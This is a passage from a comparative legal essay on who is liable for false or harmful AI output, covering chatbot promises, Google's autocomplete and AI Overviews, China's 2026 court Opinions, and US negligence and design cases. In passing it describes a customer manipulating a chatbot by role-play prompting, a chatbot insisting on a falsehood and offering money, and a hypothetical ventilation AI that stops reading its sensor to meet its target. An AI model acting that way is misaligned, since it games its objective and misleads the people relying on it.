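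A customer may have provoked the false answer even on a company's own website. Suppose the customer who bought the sofa tells the shop's chatbot to play a generous manager and agree to whatever she asks, and then gets it to confirm that she can return the sofa in ten years. Her claim for misrepresentation fails because she did not reasonably rely on the answer. A German judge would reach the same result under contract law by asking how a fair-minded reader would understand the exchange.

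The case is harder when a customer asks a leading question, such as "I've got sixty days to return this, haven't I?", and the bot agrees. The Hamm judges left open whether a business is responsible for answers that a user provokes with slanted questions, since the questions about the doctors were neutral. In a 2025 copyright case, a Munich court accepted that responsibility for an output can shift to a user who provokes it, but not when the user's prompts are simple. A similar rule seems sensible for customer service, because ordinary people often ask leading questions and a shop can test whether its bot agrees too readily. The shop should not be able to shift responsibility to the customer unless it can show that the customer was trying to trick the bot.

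The shop usually has the full record of the conversation, while the customer may have only a screenshot, as Moffatt did. Rivers held the missing evidence about fares against Air Canada, and a judge could do the same to a shop that alleges manipulation but doesn't produce the record.

### A warning next to the answer

Neither ruling deals with a chatbot that displayed a warning. Business Law Today advises companies to tell consumers about the limitations of their AI tools, and in common-law countries such a notice could matter a good deal. In the 1963 English case that established liability for careless statements, an advertising agency sued a bank after relying on its reference for one of the agency's clients. The agency lost because the bank had expressly disclaimed responsibility for the reference.

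A notice under the chat window might therefore defeat a claim like Moffatt's, either because the company never accepted responsibility for the answer or because the customer should have checked it. But the agency was a business dealing with a bank, and judges may be less willing to let a company rely on small print against a consumer. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms, but it never gave Rivers the relevant text, so he rejected the defence as unproven. Low, replying on the same mailing list, wondered whether the terms included an entire-agreement clause, under which only the written contract counts, and whether it would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

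The clinic in Hamm argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes and checks their answers. The judges found no basis for this. They thought many consumers especially trust a computer's answers because they believe machines make fewer errors than people, and said the clinic would probably not have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. A notice would give a company a more definite argument, though not every notice would help. Eckert notes that from 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are communicating with an AI system, which does not warn them that a particular answer may be wrong.

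How much a warning counts should probably depend on its wording and position. If the sofa shop's bot had written "sixty days, but please check our returns page, because only that page is binding", with a link, a customer who didn't look would have a weak claim. If it had answered only "sixty days" above a permanent line saying that AI can make mistakes, she should still win, because the shop put the bot there to answer this kind of question and could have had it copy the number from the shop's own terms.

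## Search engines that make false statements in France and Germany

The clinic in Hamm was held responsible for its chatbot's claims about its own doctors. A search engine can display false and damaging claims about strangers, even when no human wrote them. In 2013, the highest civil courts of France and Germany ruled five weeks apart on whether Google was responsible for the phrases it suggests while a user is typing, and they reached different conclusions. In 2026, a Munich court had to decide what the law requires for the summaries that Google's AI now writes.

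### An insurer and the word "escroc"

When someone typed "lyonnaise de g" into Google, the third suggestion was "lyonnaise de garantie escroc" (*escroc* means crook). The insurer Lyonnaise de garantie sued Google and the man responsible for publishing google.fr. In December 2011 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld an order to remove the suggestion and pay one euro in damages.

The claim was for public insult under the press law of 29 July 1881. That law treats a statement as defamation if it alleges a particular fact that damages someone's honour, and as an insult if it is abusive but alleges no such fact. In 2000 the Cour de cassation held that victims cannot use the general clause on fault to obtain compensation for speech that the 1881 law covers. They have to meet the press law's conditions and normally have to sue within three months of publication.

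Google argued in the lower court that it "expresses no conscious thought" through its suggestions, according to the judgment published by Lexing, a law firm. The appeal judges replied that algorithms come from human minds. Google had built the database, already filtered out pornographic, violent and hateful suggestions, and could correct others by hand. In their view, the software was only Google's way of organising and presenting thoughts that the company put into circulation.

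On 19 June 2013 the Cour de cassation (2013) quashed their decision. It held that the suggestion came from a process "purely automatic in its operation and random in its results", so Google could not have intended to make the remark or to give the words any meaning beyond their appearing side by side and their use as a search aid. The court sent the case to the Versailles appeal court.

"Random" is a strange description, because by Google's own account the software picked the phrases that users typed most often. The point about will is stronger, because insult is a criminal offence and it would be harsh to blame someone for an insult he never had in mind. But the court did not discuss what happens when a company learns of the suggestion and leaves it up, although the appeal judges had noted that the insurer complained before suing.

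The court also did not create a general excuse for automatic processes. In July 2012 the same chamber had sided with record producers who wanted Google to stop suggesting words that led users to pirated music. IRIS Legal Observations, a European newsletter on media law, reports that the judges thought removing the suggestions could help prevent infringements even if it was only partly effective. Copyright law did not require them to ask whether Google meant anything by the suggestions.

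### "Scientology" and "fraud"

In May 2010 the founder of a German company selling food supplements and cosmetics found that Google's search suggestions paired his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He said he had nothing to do with either. He and the company sued for an injunction and their legal costs, and he also asked for compensation. The courts in Cologne dismissed the claims because they thought users would learn from the suggestions only that other people had searched for these combinations or that the words appeared together on some web page, which was true.

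The Federal Court of Justice overturned this on 14 May 2013 in *Google "Autocomplete"*. It reasoned that users expect suggestions to be helpful and so assume that the added words have some real connection with the name. The suggestions therefore amounted to a statement that the founder had something to do with fraud or Scientology. The court also considered the suggestions Google's own content because Google's program had analysed what users typed and combined the words, so Google could not use the statutory protection for companies that merely store or pass on other people's information.

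Still, the judges did not hold Google liable for every harmful suggestion. They did not fault it for developing the software, which was useful and did not target anybody, and the damaging combinations arose only because of what users had typed. They could blame Google only for failing to take precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the function impossible or unreasonably difficult to run, so Google generally had to act only once it knew of a violation, and then also had to prevent similar ones. The Cologne appeal court had to decide whether Google had neglected this duty.

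### The publishers and the scam

A Munich publishing house sells its books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete offered the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) alongside the shop's name. Searches for the two together produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's generative AI writes from web pages and displays with links to them. Two versions, from 20 and 26 January, began with "Yes" and attributed dubious business practices to the publisher. The first also named one of its subsidiaries. Both listed signs of the alleged scam, such as subscription traps, frequent name changes and bills for phone calls that never took place, and then advised readers what to do.

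The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different company and did not mention the publishers. The AI had mixed them up with unrelated businesses.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

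### Why the court held Google directly liable

In its judgment of 28 May, the court relied on two provisions of the German Civil Code, which has been in force since 1900 (LG München I, 2026). Under section 823(1), anyone who intentionally or carelessly injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right" must pay damages. This is narrower than the French clause because it lists the interests it protects and generally leaves out pure economic loss. But courts have long counted a person's right to reputation as an "other right", and they extend this to companies.

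Section 1004 lets an owner demand that someone stop interfering with his property. Courts extend it by analogy to the rights in section 823, and it does not require fault. The publishers sought an injunction, not money, so they did not have to prove that Google had been careless.

German law calls a person who interferes with another's rights a *Störer*, or infringer. A direct infringer causes the interference himself, while an indirect infringer contributes to somebody else's. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice treated search engines as indirect infringers for their lists of links, which means they have to react only after specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that nobody could make sense of the internet without search engines, and that their operators usually have no contact with the authors of the pages they list.

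The Munich judges held Google responsible for the overviews as a direct infringer. The AI had answered the user's question with "Yes" and presented the material in its own words under its own headings. Above all, the overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the alleged connection with the dubious firms. The claims counted as Google's own because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

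The judges also explained why the arguments for limiting search engines' liability did not apply to AI summaries. People can find their way around the internet with links alone, so the summaries are a convenience. Google can check a summary by comparing it with the pages behind it, without contacting a third party. The publishers could not sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the claims. If Google had to react only to obvious violations, nobody would be liable for an invented claim that took some investigation to disprove.

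The 2013 autocomplete ruling was closer to the publishers' case, since the Federal Court had also treated the suggestions as Google's own content. The Munich judges distinguished it because a suggestion is part of a question, whereas an overview is an answer. That is true, but the Federal Court was mainly worried that no operator can check everything in advance. The Munich judges replied that Google had not shown that liability would make AI search impossible. They added that even if Google had to check only after notice, the publishers had given notice by email and through the form, and Google still had not compared the text with its sources. So Google would also have lost under a notice rule, as long as the rule was not limited to obvious violations.

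### Hosting, links and customer reviews

Google invoked the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects a company from liability for other people's information that it stores until the company learns that the information is illegal. The judges refused this protection because the overviews were Google's own content. They also noted that the Act leaves national courts free to order even a protected company to end a violation.

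Google also argued that users see the links, understand that the summary rests on other people's pages, and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users may be able to check, but a person who makes a false statement does not escape liability just because readers could discover that it is false. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, which many people read without turning to the article inside, and to teasers on websites. The overview made sense by itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the function would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links before believing it.

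Google's best factual argument was that customers had complained online about the publishers, for example about subscriptions they had paid for but not received. The judges thought unverified reviews by unknown users proved little. Because Google's claims about the publishers were so damaging, it had to show they were true, and it did not.

The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with the same maximum fine as in Hamm, and refused to limit the order to Germany. As with the clinic's reprogrammed bot, the new wording of the overview was not enough to avoid the order without a binding promise not to repeat the claims. The publishers lost on two claims. They had offered no evidence against the first, that they worked with a particular debt collector, and the judges did not think it damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other claim had never appeared in the overviews.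 Google must pay 80% of the court costs.

Google told reporters that it invests heavily in the quality of its overviews and would appeal, according to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. There appears to be no appeal ruling yet.

### When nobody meant it

Google avoided liability in France because no person had intended the insult, whereas in Munich the absence of a human author counted slightly against the company. The Munich judges treated the phrase about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law strongly protects, but gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed nobody's conviction.

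Much of the difference comes from the rules involved, because an insult requires someone who utters it, whereas liability under section 1004 depends only on who caused the interference. If a factory's chimney drops soot on a neighbour's washing, the owner's lack of intent is no defence. But the two courts in 2013 also disagreed about how people read search suggestions, which doesn't depend on the statute. The French judges thought that a name next to "crook" had no meaning of its own, while the German judges thought that users would suspect a connection. The German view is more realistic, since few people who saw "fraud" suggested after their dentist's name would think only about other users' searches.

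If the publishers had sued over the overviews in France, the 2013 ruling would help Google less than it did with autocomplete, because whole sentences have a meaning of their own. Google could still argue that it had no will to make the statements, since "automatic" and "random" describe a language model at least as well as they described autocomplete. A judge who followed the ruling literally would reject a claim under the press law, and the publishers might not be able to rely on the general clause instead.

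Publishers could probably use article 1240 for some of the claims, though, because French courts apply it to criticism of a firm's products or services, but not to attacks on the firm itself. A false claim that a publisher fails to unlock digital content that customers have paid for is probably criticism of its services, and the publisher could argue that Google was at fault for leaving the claim online after a complaint. A claim that the publisher runs a scam probably attacks the firm. The more serious accusation would then be harder to stop, which is a good reason for French judges to confine the 2013 ruling to search suggestions.

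### Liability from the start or after notice

The facts in the Munich case supported direct liability because the AI had invented the connection and Google had not corrected it after a complaint. Direct liability will be harder to justify in other cases. For example, an overview might confuse a bakery in Kassel with another of the same name that hygiene inspectors have closed. The owner might complain the day after the text appears, and Google might correct it a day later.

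Under the 2013 rule, Google has done what it had to do, and the owner has no claim. Under the Munich rule, Google was an infringer from Monday, so she can still demand a binding promise or an injunction, and probably the cost of her lawyer's letter. To recover damages for a wedding cake order lost on Monday evening, she would also have to prove that Google was careless. The Munich judges did not have to consider that question.

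Google can fairly object that it would be liable for errors it did not know about, in texts that its software writes anew for each search and may never repeat. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that this could greatly expand liability and encourage excessive moderation. The risk is real, because the easiest way for a search engine to avoid injunctions would be to stop summarising anything negative about a business, and users would then also lose accurate warnings about scams.

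The objection is strongest when an overview faithfully repeats someone else's false claim. Google cannot discover the error by comparing the summary with its sources, and the victim can sue the person who wrote the original. Yet the Munich judges held Google liable even for claims that may have come from customer reviews, partly because the AI had reworded them. Every summary rewords its sources, so this reason would apply to all of them. It would be better to make the operator directly liable for claims its software invents, which it can at least look for by checking summaries against their sources. For claims the software merely passes on, a notice rule, such as Chinese law has for online platforms, seems enough.

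### Berlin and Aachen

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled much more favourably to Google. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews and AI Mode, which lets users put questions to Google's AI, named cheap imitations of its perfumes when users asked for "scent twins". In LG Berlin II (2026), the court held that an ordinary user recognises such summaries as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. The judges also thought that Google does not steer what the summaries contain. Grünecker finds this view closer to how AI search works in practice.

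The Berlin ruling conflicts with the Munich judgment less than these statements suggest. The perfume company relied mainly on EU trademark law, which required it to show that Google used the brands in its own commercial communication. The EU's Court of Justice had held in 2010 that Google does not do this even when it sells brand names to advertisers as keywords. The claim for unfair competition failed because a perfume seller and a search engine do not compete with each other. The judges did not have to deal with invented facts, and the company expressly did not complain that Google had failed to act after notice. Google can still cite the Berlin judges' view of users when it appeals against the Munich judgment.

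In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a commentary on the Munich ruling, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability. He cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, but not the one from Berlin. A more recent ruling, described in Pfitzer's *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026), supports him. In August 2026 a doctor, until recently a professor at a university hospital, learned that AI Mode attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that concerned a different former professor. He wrote to Google the same day, but it declined to act, even after a lawyer's letter in September. The Aachen regional court then prohibited the false answers in an interim injunction and held Google responsible as a *Störer*. Since Google had not acted on complaints in either Munich or Aachen, neither court had to decide a case like the bakery's, in which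 the mistake is corrected as soon as the search engine's operator is notified.

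## China's fault clause and generative AI

In China, the bakery's owner would probably have no claim against a search engine that corrected its AI summary within a day. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on disputes involving AI. Under one of them, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public is liable for output that damages someone's reputation if the company receives a complaint and does not act promptly. The provisions also make fault liability the normal rule for harm done with AI. A court in Hangzhou had already applied that rule to a chatbot in China's first ruling on AI hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

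### A campus that did not exist

Song and Wu (2026) describe the case in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report for the court system's newspaper. On 29 June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a certain university, and it described a campus that the university does not have. When he told it that it was wrong, it insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its answer proved false. After he gave it the admissions information from the university's website, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

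He probably lost in the first half of December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, dates the judgment to that month and cites a notice of 29 December in which the court announced that the judgment had already taken effect. A Chinese first-instance judgment normally takes effect only after 15 days without an appeal. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the judgment to January 2026, which can't be right because the court's notice came earlier. By February 2026 the court had not published the full text.

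### The promise of 100,000 yuan

The user argued that the company had to honour its chatbot's promise. In Chinese law, as in German law, such a promise binds a company only if it is the company's declaration of intent, a statement that it intends to be legally bound. The judges held that AI cannot make such a declaration, or be the company's agent, representative or messenger, because it is not a person in law.

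That reasoning alone would go too far, because an airline's booking system isn't a person either, yet the airline is bound by sales made through it. The judges therefore also asked whether the promise was the company's own. They found that the company had not used the model to state or convey its intentions and had never said it would be bound by the model's output. They also found that neither general opinion nor business custom gave the user good reason to rely on a promise the model had generated at random. A German court would probably have reached the same result by asking how a reasonable reader would understand an offer of 100,000 yuan made in the middle of an argument about a campus.

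Other chatbots could still bind the companies that use them. A hotel that lets a bot quote prices and confirm rooms is using it to convey the hotel's intentions, and guests reasonably rely on the answers. The ruling is less encouraging for a security guard mentioned in Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. An AI had offered him 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with the company behind it and had proposed a signing date.

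Air Canada was held liable for what its bot told Jake Moffatt, but the Hangzhou company was not held liable for its bot's promise. The airline's bot was explaining the airline's own fares to a customer, who believed it and so paid more for his flights. The Chinese bot was answering a question about a university, not about its provider's own business. The user had already told the bot it was wrong when it offered the money, and he could not show any loss. The Chinese company also had evidence of its precautions, whereas Air Canada offered none. If the Chinese bot had misstated the price of its provider's own subscription, the two cases would have been much more similar.

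### Service or product

Without a binding promise, the user needed a rule that would make the company liable for the false answer itself. Under the first paragraph of article 1165 of China's 2020 Civil Code, anyone who through fault infringes another person's civil rights or interests and causes harm is liable. This general clause closely resembles article 1240 of the French code. Chinese law presumes fault, or imposes liability without it, only where a statute provides for this. Product liability is strict, so the judges had to decide whether the chatbot was a product.

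The judges decided that the chatbot was a service. A 2023 regulation on generative AI uses that word, but a label in a regulation about supervising companies is weak evidence of who should bear a customer's loss. The judges' other reasons deserve more attention. They reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose, so there is no workable standard for testing its quality, and that its answers are not usually very dangerous and the provider has little ability to foresee or control them. They also feared that strict liability would burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

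Lack of control is an odd reason for rejecting strict liability, which exists for harm that careful people fail to prevent. The lack of a quality standard is a better reason, because a judge who cannot say how accurate a chatbot should be will struggle to call it defective. Choosing fault over strict liability probably made no difference to this user, because Chinese product liability covers injury and damage to other property, and he had suffered neither.

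Chinese courts apply product liability to some software. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describe a case from the city of Huaihua in which a consumer bought an electric car because of the seller's claims about its automatic emergency braking, which turned out to have substantial limits. The manual warned that the system only assisted the driver, but the court held that the system fell short of the safety that consumers may reasonably expect.

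The Supreme People's Court has kept this division. Sun (2026) explains in *规则转译* that AI with a physical form, such as a self-driving car, falls under product liability. To decide whether it is defective, judges consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user has. Generative AI mostly produces information, so its providers are liable only if they are at fault.

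This division becomes less clear when a chatbot is built into a toy. If a talking bear tells a child to swallow a battery, her parents can argue that the bear is a defective product, but if the same model produces the same words on a phone, they have to prove that somebody was careless. The difference resembles the one between the spraying robot and the gardening chatbot in Belgium. Other countries may draw the line elsewhere. In the United States, at least one court has allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot app to proceed.

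### Care, harm and causation

The Hangzhou user said that because of the false answer he had lost the chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing his rights. These losses were purely economic, so the judges could find that the company had acted unlawfully only if it had breached a duty of care. If the chatbot had damaged his reputation or property, they could have treated that injury as a sign that the company had acted unlawfully.

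A provider's duty to its users depends on the content. It must strictly screen out material that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University commenting on the case for the newspaper, considers this an obligation of result, so a provider is at fault as soon as its model produces such material. For accuracy, the provider has only a duty of reasonable care, which here means taking the technical precautions that are usual in the industry. It must also warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them immediately when important interests are at stake.

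The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them. The judges found that these measures were enough.

The judges seem to have been generous to the company. If every company's chatbot invents things, doing what the others do is weak evidence of care. The user also had more reason to complain about the bot's insistence than about its first mistake. A stricter judge might have asked whether the company had tested how its bot reacts when users contradict it, much as the judges in Hamm expected the clinic to test for an obvious question. Choosing a university is also arguably important enough to require an immediate warning. King & Wood Mallesons, however, describes that duty more narrowly, as covering professional questions about personal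 safety or property, which would exclude a question about a campus.

The claim would have failed even if the company had been careless. The user produced no evidence that he had missed an application or spent any money. On causation, the judges used a test of adequacy, which is whether the conduct would ordinarily make such harm likely. They concluded that the false answer had not materially affected his decision about applying, since he had found the right information himself.

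So the judges did not strictly need to set out the provider's duties to decide the case, and another court may examine the precautions more closely when the victim has suffered real harm. King & Wood Mallesons considers it unsettled what providers must do to protect children, elderly people and people with mental illness. The Hangzhou judges did say that services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements.

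### What the Opinions are

The Hangzhou ruling does not bind other courts. Chinese courts publish "typical cases" as guidance, but those that the Supreme People's Court has not designated may have limited authority, according to National Law Review. The ruling matters far less than the 24 provisions of September 2026, titled *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*.

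The Supreme People's Court issued the Opinions as a policy document rather than a judicial interpretation, which lower courts must follow and can cite as a legal basis for their judgments. According to *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026), a page from the specialist blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, the court intends interpretations to be long-lasting and is often slow to draft them. China has no general AI statute, and the Opinions don't replace one. They guide judges in applying existing laws, but they carry significant practical authority, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

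A judge in Chengdu would therefore cite article 1165 as the legal basis for her decision and use the Opinions to explain how she had applied it. If she ignored them, she would risk reversal on appeal, because appellate judges use them too. The Supreme People's Court also plans to guide judges on the remaining questions through its case database and an online service that answers their queries.

### How judges are to assess fault

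The court published the text in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). Under article 3, judges apply article 1165 unless a statute provides for presumed fault or strict liability. To decide whether and how seriously someone was at fault, they consider how people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, and how much harm it could do and to whom. They also consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the damage.

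Article 3 does not specify which way each factor counts. A system's autonomy could help its provider, since the Hangzhou judges were lenient partly because the company could not foresee its model's answers. It could also count against the provider, because a company that releases a system it cannot predict has more reason to take precautions. The British Taskforce's view supports the second reading, but a Chinese judge could adopt either.

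The role of control is clearer. Ivy Liang describes copyright cases about the Japanese superhero Ultraman, in which courts held AI platforms liable because users could upload pictures of him and train models to produce lookalikes. She concludes that courts expect more of a platform that has control and makes money from the service. By the same logic, the Opinions allow judges to clear developers who give away pieces of code and disclose the risks. In *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, An Ranran (2026) reports the drafters' explanation that such developers earn nothing from the code and can rarely control what others do with it.

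### Complaints about false statements

Article 7 covers AI output that violates someone's reputation, privacy or similar personal rights. If the victim notifies the provider, identifies herself and supplies preliminary evidence, the provider is liable for the damage unless it promptly stops generating the content or takes other necessary measures. A user who maliciously prompts the model to produce such content is also liable.

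The drafters borrowed the fault clause from the Civil Code's rule for online platforms. Jiang (2026), in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, reports that they think harm by generative AI closely resembles older kinds of online infringement. The Munich judges rejected a similar comparison in the publishers' case. They had the better argument, because the victim of an invented claim may have nobody else to sue.

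The Supreme People's Court's judicial committee saw some of this danger when it reviewed the draft. Its members insisted that companies cannot take the profits without bearing responsibility. They said courts might apply article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a provider liable even without notice if it knew or should have known of an infringement. But article 1197 concerns infringements by the platform's users, so it fits badly when the model itself made up the accusation. A judge could more easily rely on article 3, for example if the company's own tests had shown that its model often confuses people who share a name. Jiang mentions a case in which a court held a provider liable because its AI had invented criminal charges.

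### Evidence and the young industry

Neither article 7 nor article 1197 helps much when a false answer costs its reader money. Suppose Chen, who runs a noodle shop in Chengdu, asks a general chatbot when her tax return is due. It gives the wrong month, and she has to pay a 6,000 yuan penalty. Unlike the Hangzhou user, she can show a real loss and its cause. The provider will point to its warnings and its retrieval system. To prove that these were not enough, Chen needs to know how often the model gets tax deadlines wrong and whether the provider knew. Only the provider has records of this, and an expert would cost her more than the penalty.

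Someone harmed by generative AI has less to prove if the harm is copyright infringement. According to Meng's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026), a copyright claimant has to show only that the AI produced the content and that the content is substantially similar to her work. A developer who denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works. Li Jian, a senior judge at the Supreme People's Court, explained that AI is complex and opaque and that outsiders cannot get this evidence.

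The same is true of Chen's tax deadline, but the Opinions offer her much less. Under article 17, judges must guide the parties in producing evidence and use experts on technical questions. Chinese judges can also order a party to hand over documents it controls, and can hold a refusal against it. A determined judge could use these powers to get the test results, but Chen cannot count on having one. If providers had to disclose such records in every case, courts could check whether the providers had been careful, without making them strictly liable.

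There are serious arguments for protecting providers. Xiao Wan, a senior judge at the Hangzhou court, warned in the newspaper of a "chilling effect" if courts imposed strict liability so early in a technology's development. *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reports that Supreme People's Court president Zhang Jun similarly spoke of a "margin for error" in innovation in his 2026 report to the legislature. A fault standard also lets judges require more of providers as precautions improve. People ask general chatbots about almost anything, so a provider that had to pay for every costly mistake could hardly estimate what it might owe, and it might stop answering tax questions altogether.

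But the industry's size exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40% on the year before, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). Companies in an industry that large can buy insurance or spread losses over all their customers, while Chen has to bear hers alone. The balance may also reflect the drafting process, in which the court consulted industry, scholars, local courts and government bodies but not the general public, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor.

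The generative AI industry's youth is least convincing as a reason to require proof of fault when the harm is physical injury. A diabetic who gets too much insulin from an AI-controlled pump can rely on product liability. If a chatbot persuades her to inject the same dose, she has to prove that the provider was careless, even though AI-controlled pumps also come from a young industry.

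## Negligence and defective design in the United States and England

In England and the United States too, a diabetic who injected too much insulin on a chatbot's advice would usually have to prove carelessness, because common-law judges apply negligence to most harm done by software. Some American claimants have also argued that a company designed its software badly, and a jury in Miami awarded $243 million on that basis.

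### What a careful developer has to do

Suppose a firm sells an AI system that runs the ventilation at swimming pools as cheaply as possible. The system learns that the fans start whenever the air sensor gives a high reading, so it stops reading the sensor. Fumes build up over the water, and a swimmer, Nadia, spends a week in hospital.

Nadia has no contract with the firm, so she sues in negligence. She must show that the firm owed her a duty of care, which is fairly easy for a physical injury, since carelessness in developing pool ventilation obviously puts swimmers at risk. To prove a breach, she must identify something a reasonable developer would have done and this one didn't, such as fitting an alarm that the software couldn't switch off.

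Some American judges decide whether a defendant was careless by comparing costs, following a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if the precaution would have cost less (B) than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L), or B < P × L. If the alarm costs $50,000 and removes a 2% risk of a $10 million accident, leaving it out is careless, because the expected loss is $200,000. Nadia must then prove causation: that the alarm would have saved her and that her injury was a foreseeable result of leaving it out.

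Foreseeability affects all three steps. It determines whom the developer has to protect, how likely the harm seemed beforehand, and which consequences the developer has to pay for. But what counts as foreseeable depends on how a judge describes the accident. In 1963 the House of Lords allowed the claim of a boy who was burned when a workmen's lamp fell into a manhole and exploded. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable. The next year the Court of Appeal rejected the claim of a factory worker who was burned when a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals and the vat erupted. The judges thought that only a splash was foreseeable and that an eruption was a different kind of accident.

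Nadia's lawyer will therefore describe the event as bad air at a swimming pool, while the firm's lawyer will describe it as a control system ignoring its own sensor, which none of the engineers had imagined. Nadia has the better argument, because poor ventilation is the danger the system was there to prevent. If the system had done something with no obvious link to ventilation, the firm's argument would be much stronger. Hand's formula doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of harm from behaviour that nobody has thought of.

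Courts also expect developers to foresee more as experience accumulates, so the first person hurt by a new kind of behaviour has the weakest claim. Researchers have described many AI systems that met a target by cheating, and a firm that claimed in 2026 never to have heard of this would sound careless.

### A boy and a chatbot in Florida

American claimants have partly avoided this problem by suing over choices people made in designing the software. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted to it, spent more time alone and gave up basketball. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. He took his own life in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a character he felt he had fallen in love with.

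Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on a similar model. Her claims included negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed.

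The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty. Florida law normally holds someone liable for another person's suicide only if they had taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia admitted that nobody had taken custody of Sewell. But the state's Supreme Court had held in 1992 that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for others owes them a duty if they can control the risk. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the risks, partly because Google employees had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. Conway considered releasing the app despite those risks enough to create a duty. She did not require the company to have foreseen any particular conversation.

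Conway then had to decide whether the app was a product. American courts generally don't apply product liability to ideas and words, and one had rejected a mother's claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when a claimant said that it had distracted a driver. Conway therefore allowed Garcia's claims so far as they concerned the app's design. Garcia complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters stutter and appear to type like people.

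This distinction will be hard to apply at trial. A character's "uhm" is both a design choice and a word, and by his mother's account, Sewell was harmed mostly by what the characters wrote. Conway answered that those conversations were only possible because of the design. To win on that basis, Garcia would have had to prove, for instance, that an age check would have kept a determined 14-year-old off the app.

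The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives users a right to receive what the characters write. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. If a higher court disagrees, claims over chatbots will become much harder to win in the United States. Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as a component supplier and for knowingly assisting the developer, but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused severe distress.

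The ruling did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. The parties appear to have settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide either question. The American chapter of the guide to which Dai and colleagues contributed treats the case as confirmation that courts are extending design-based claims to AI systems. One trial judge's order, which does not bind other judges, is weak support for that conclusion. Eric Goldman, a law professor, writes in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may offer claimants "false hope".

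### Two jury verdicts

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design and failure to warn. Tesla replied that the distracted driver was entirely to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025).

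On 1 August 2025 the jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside.

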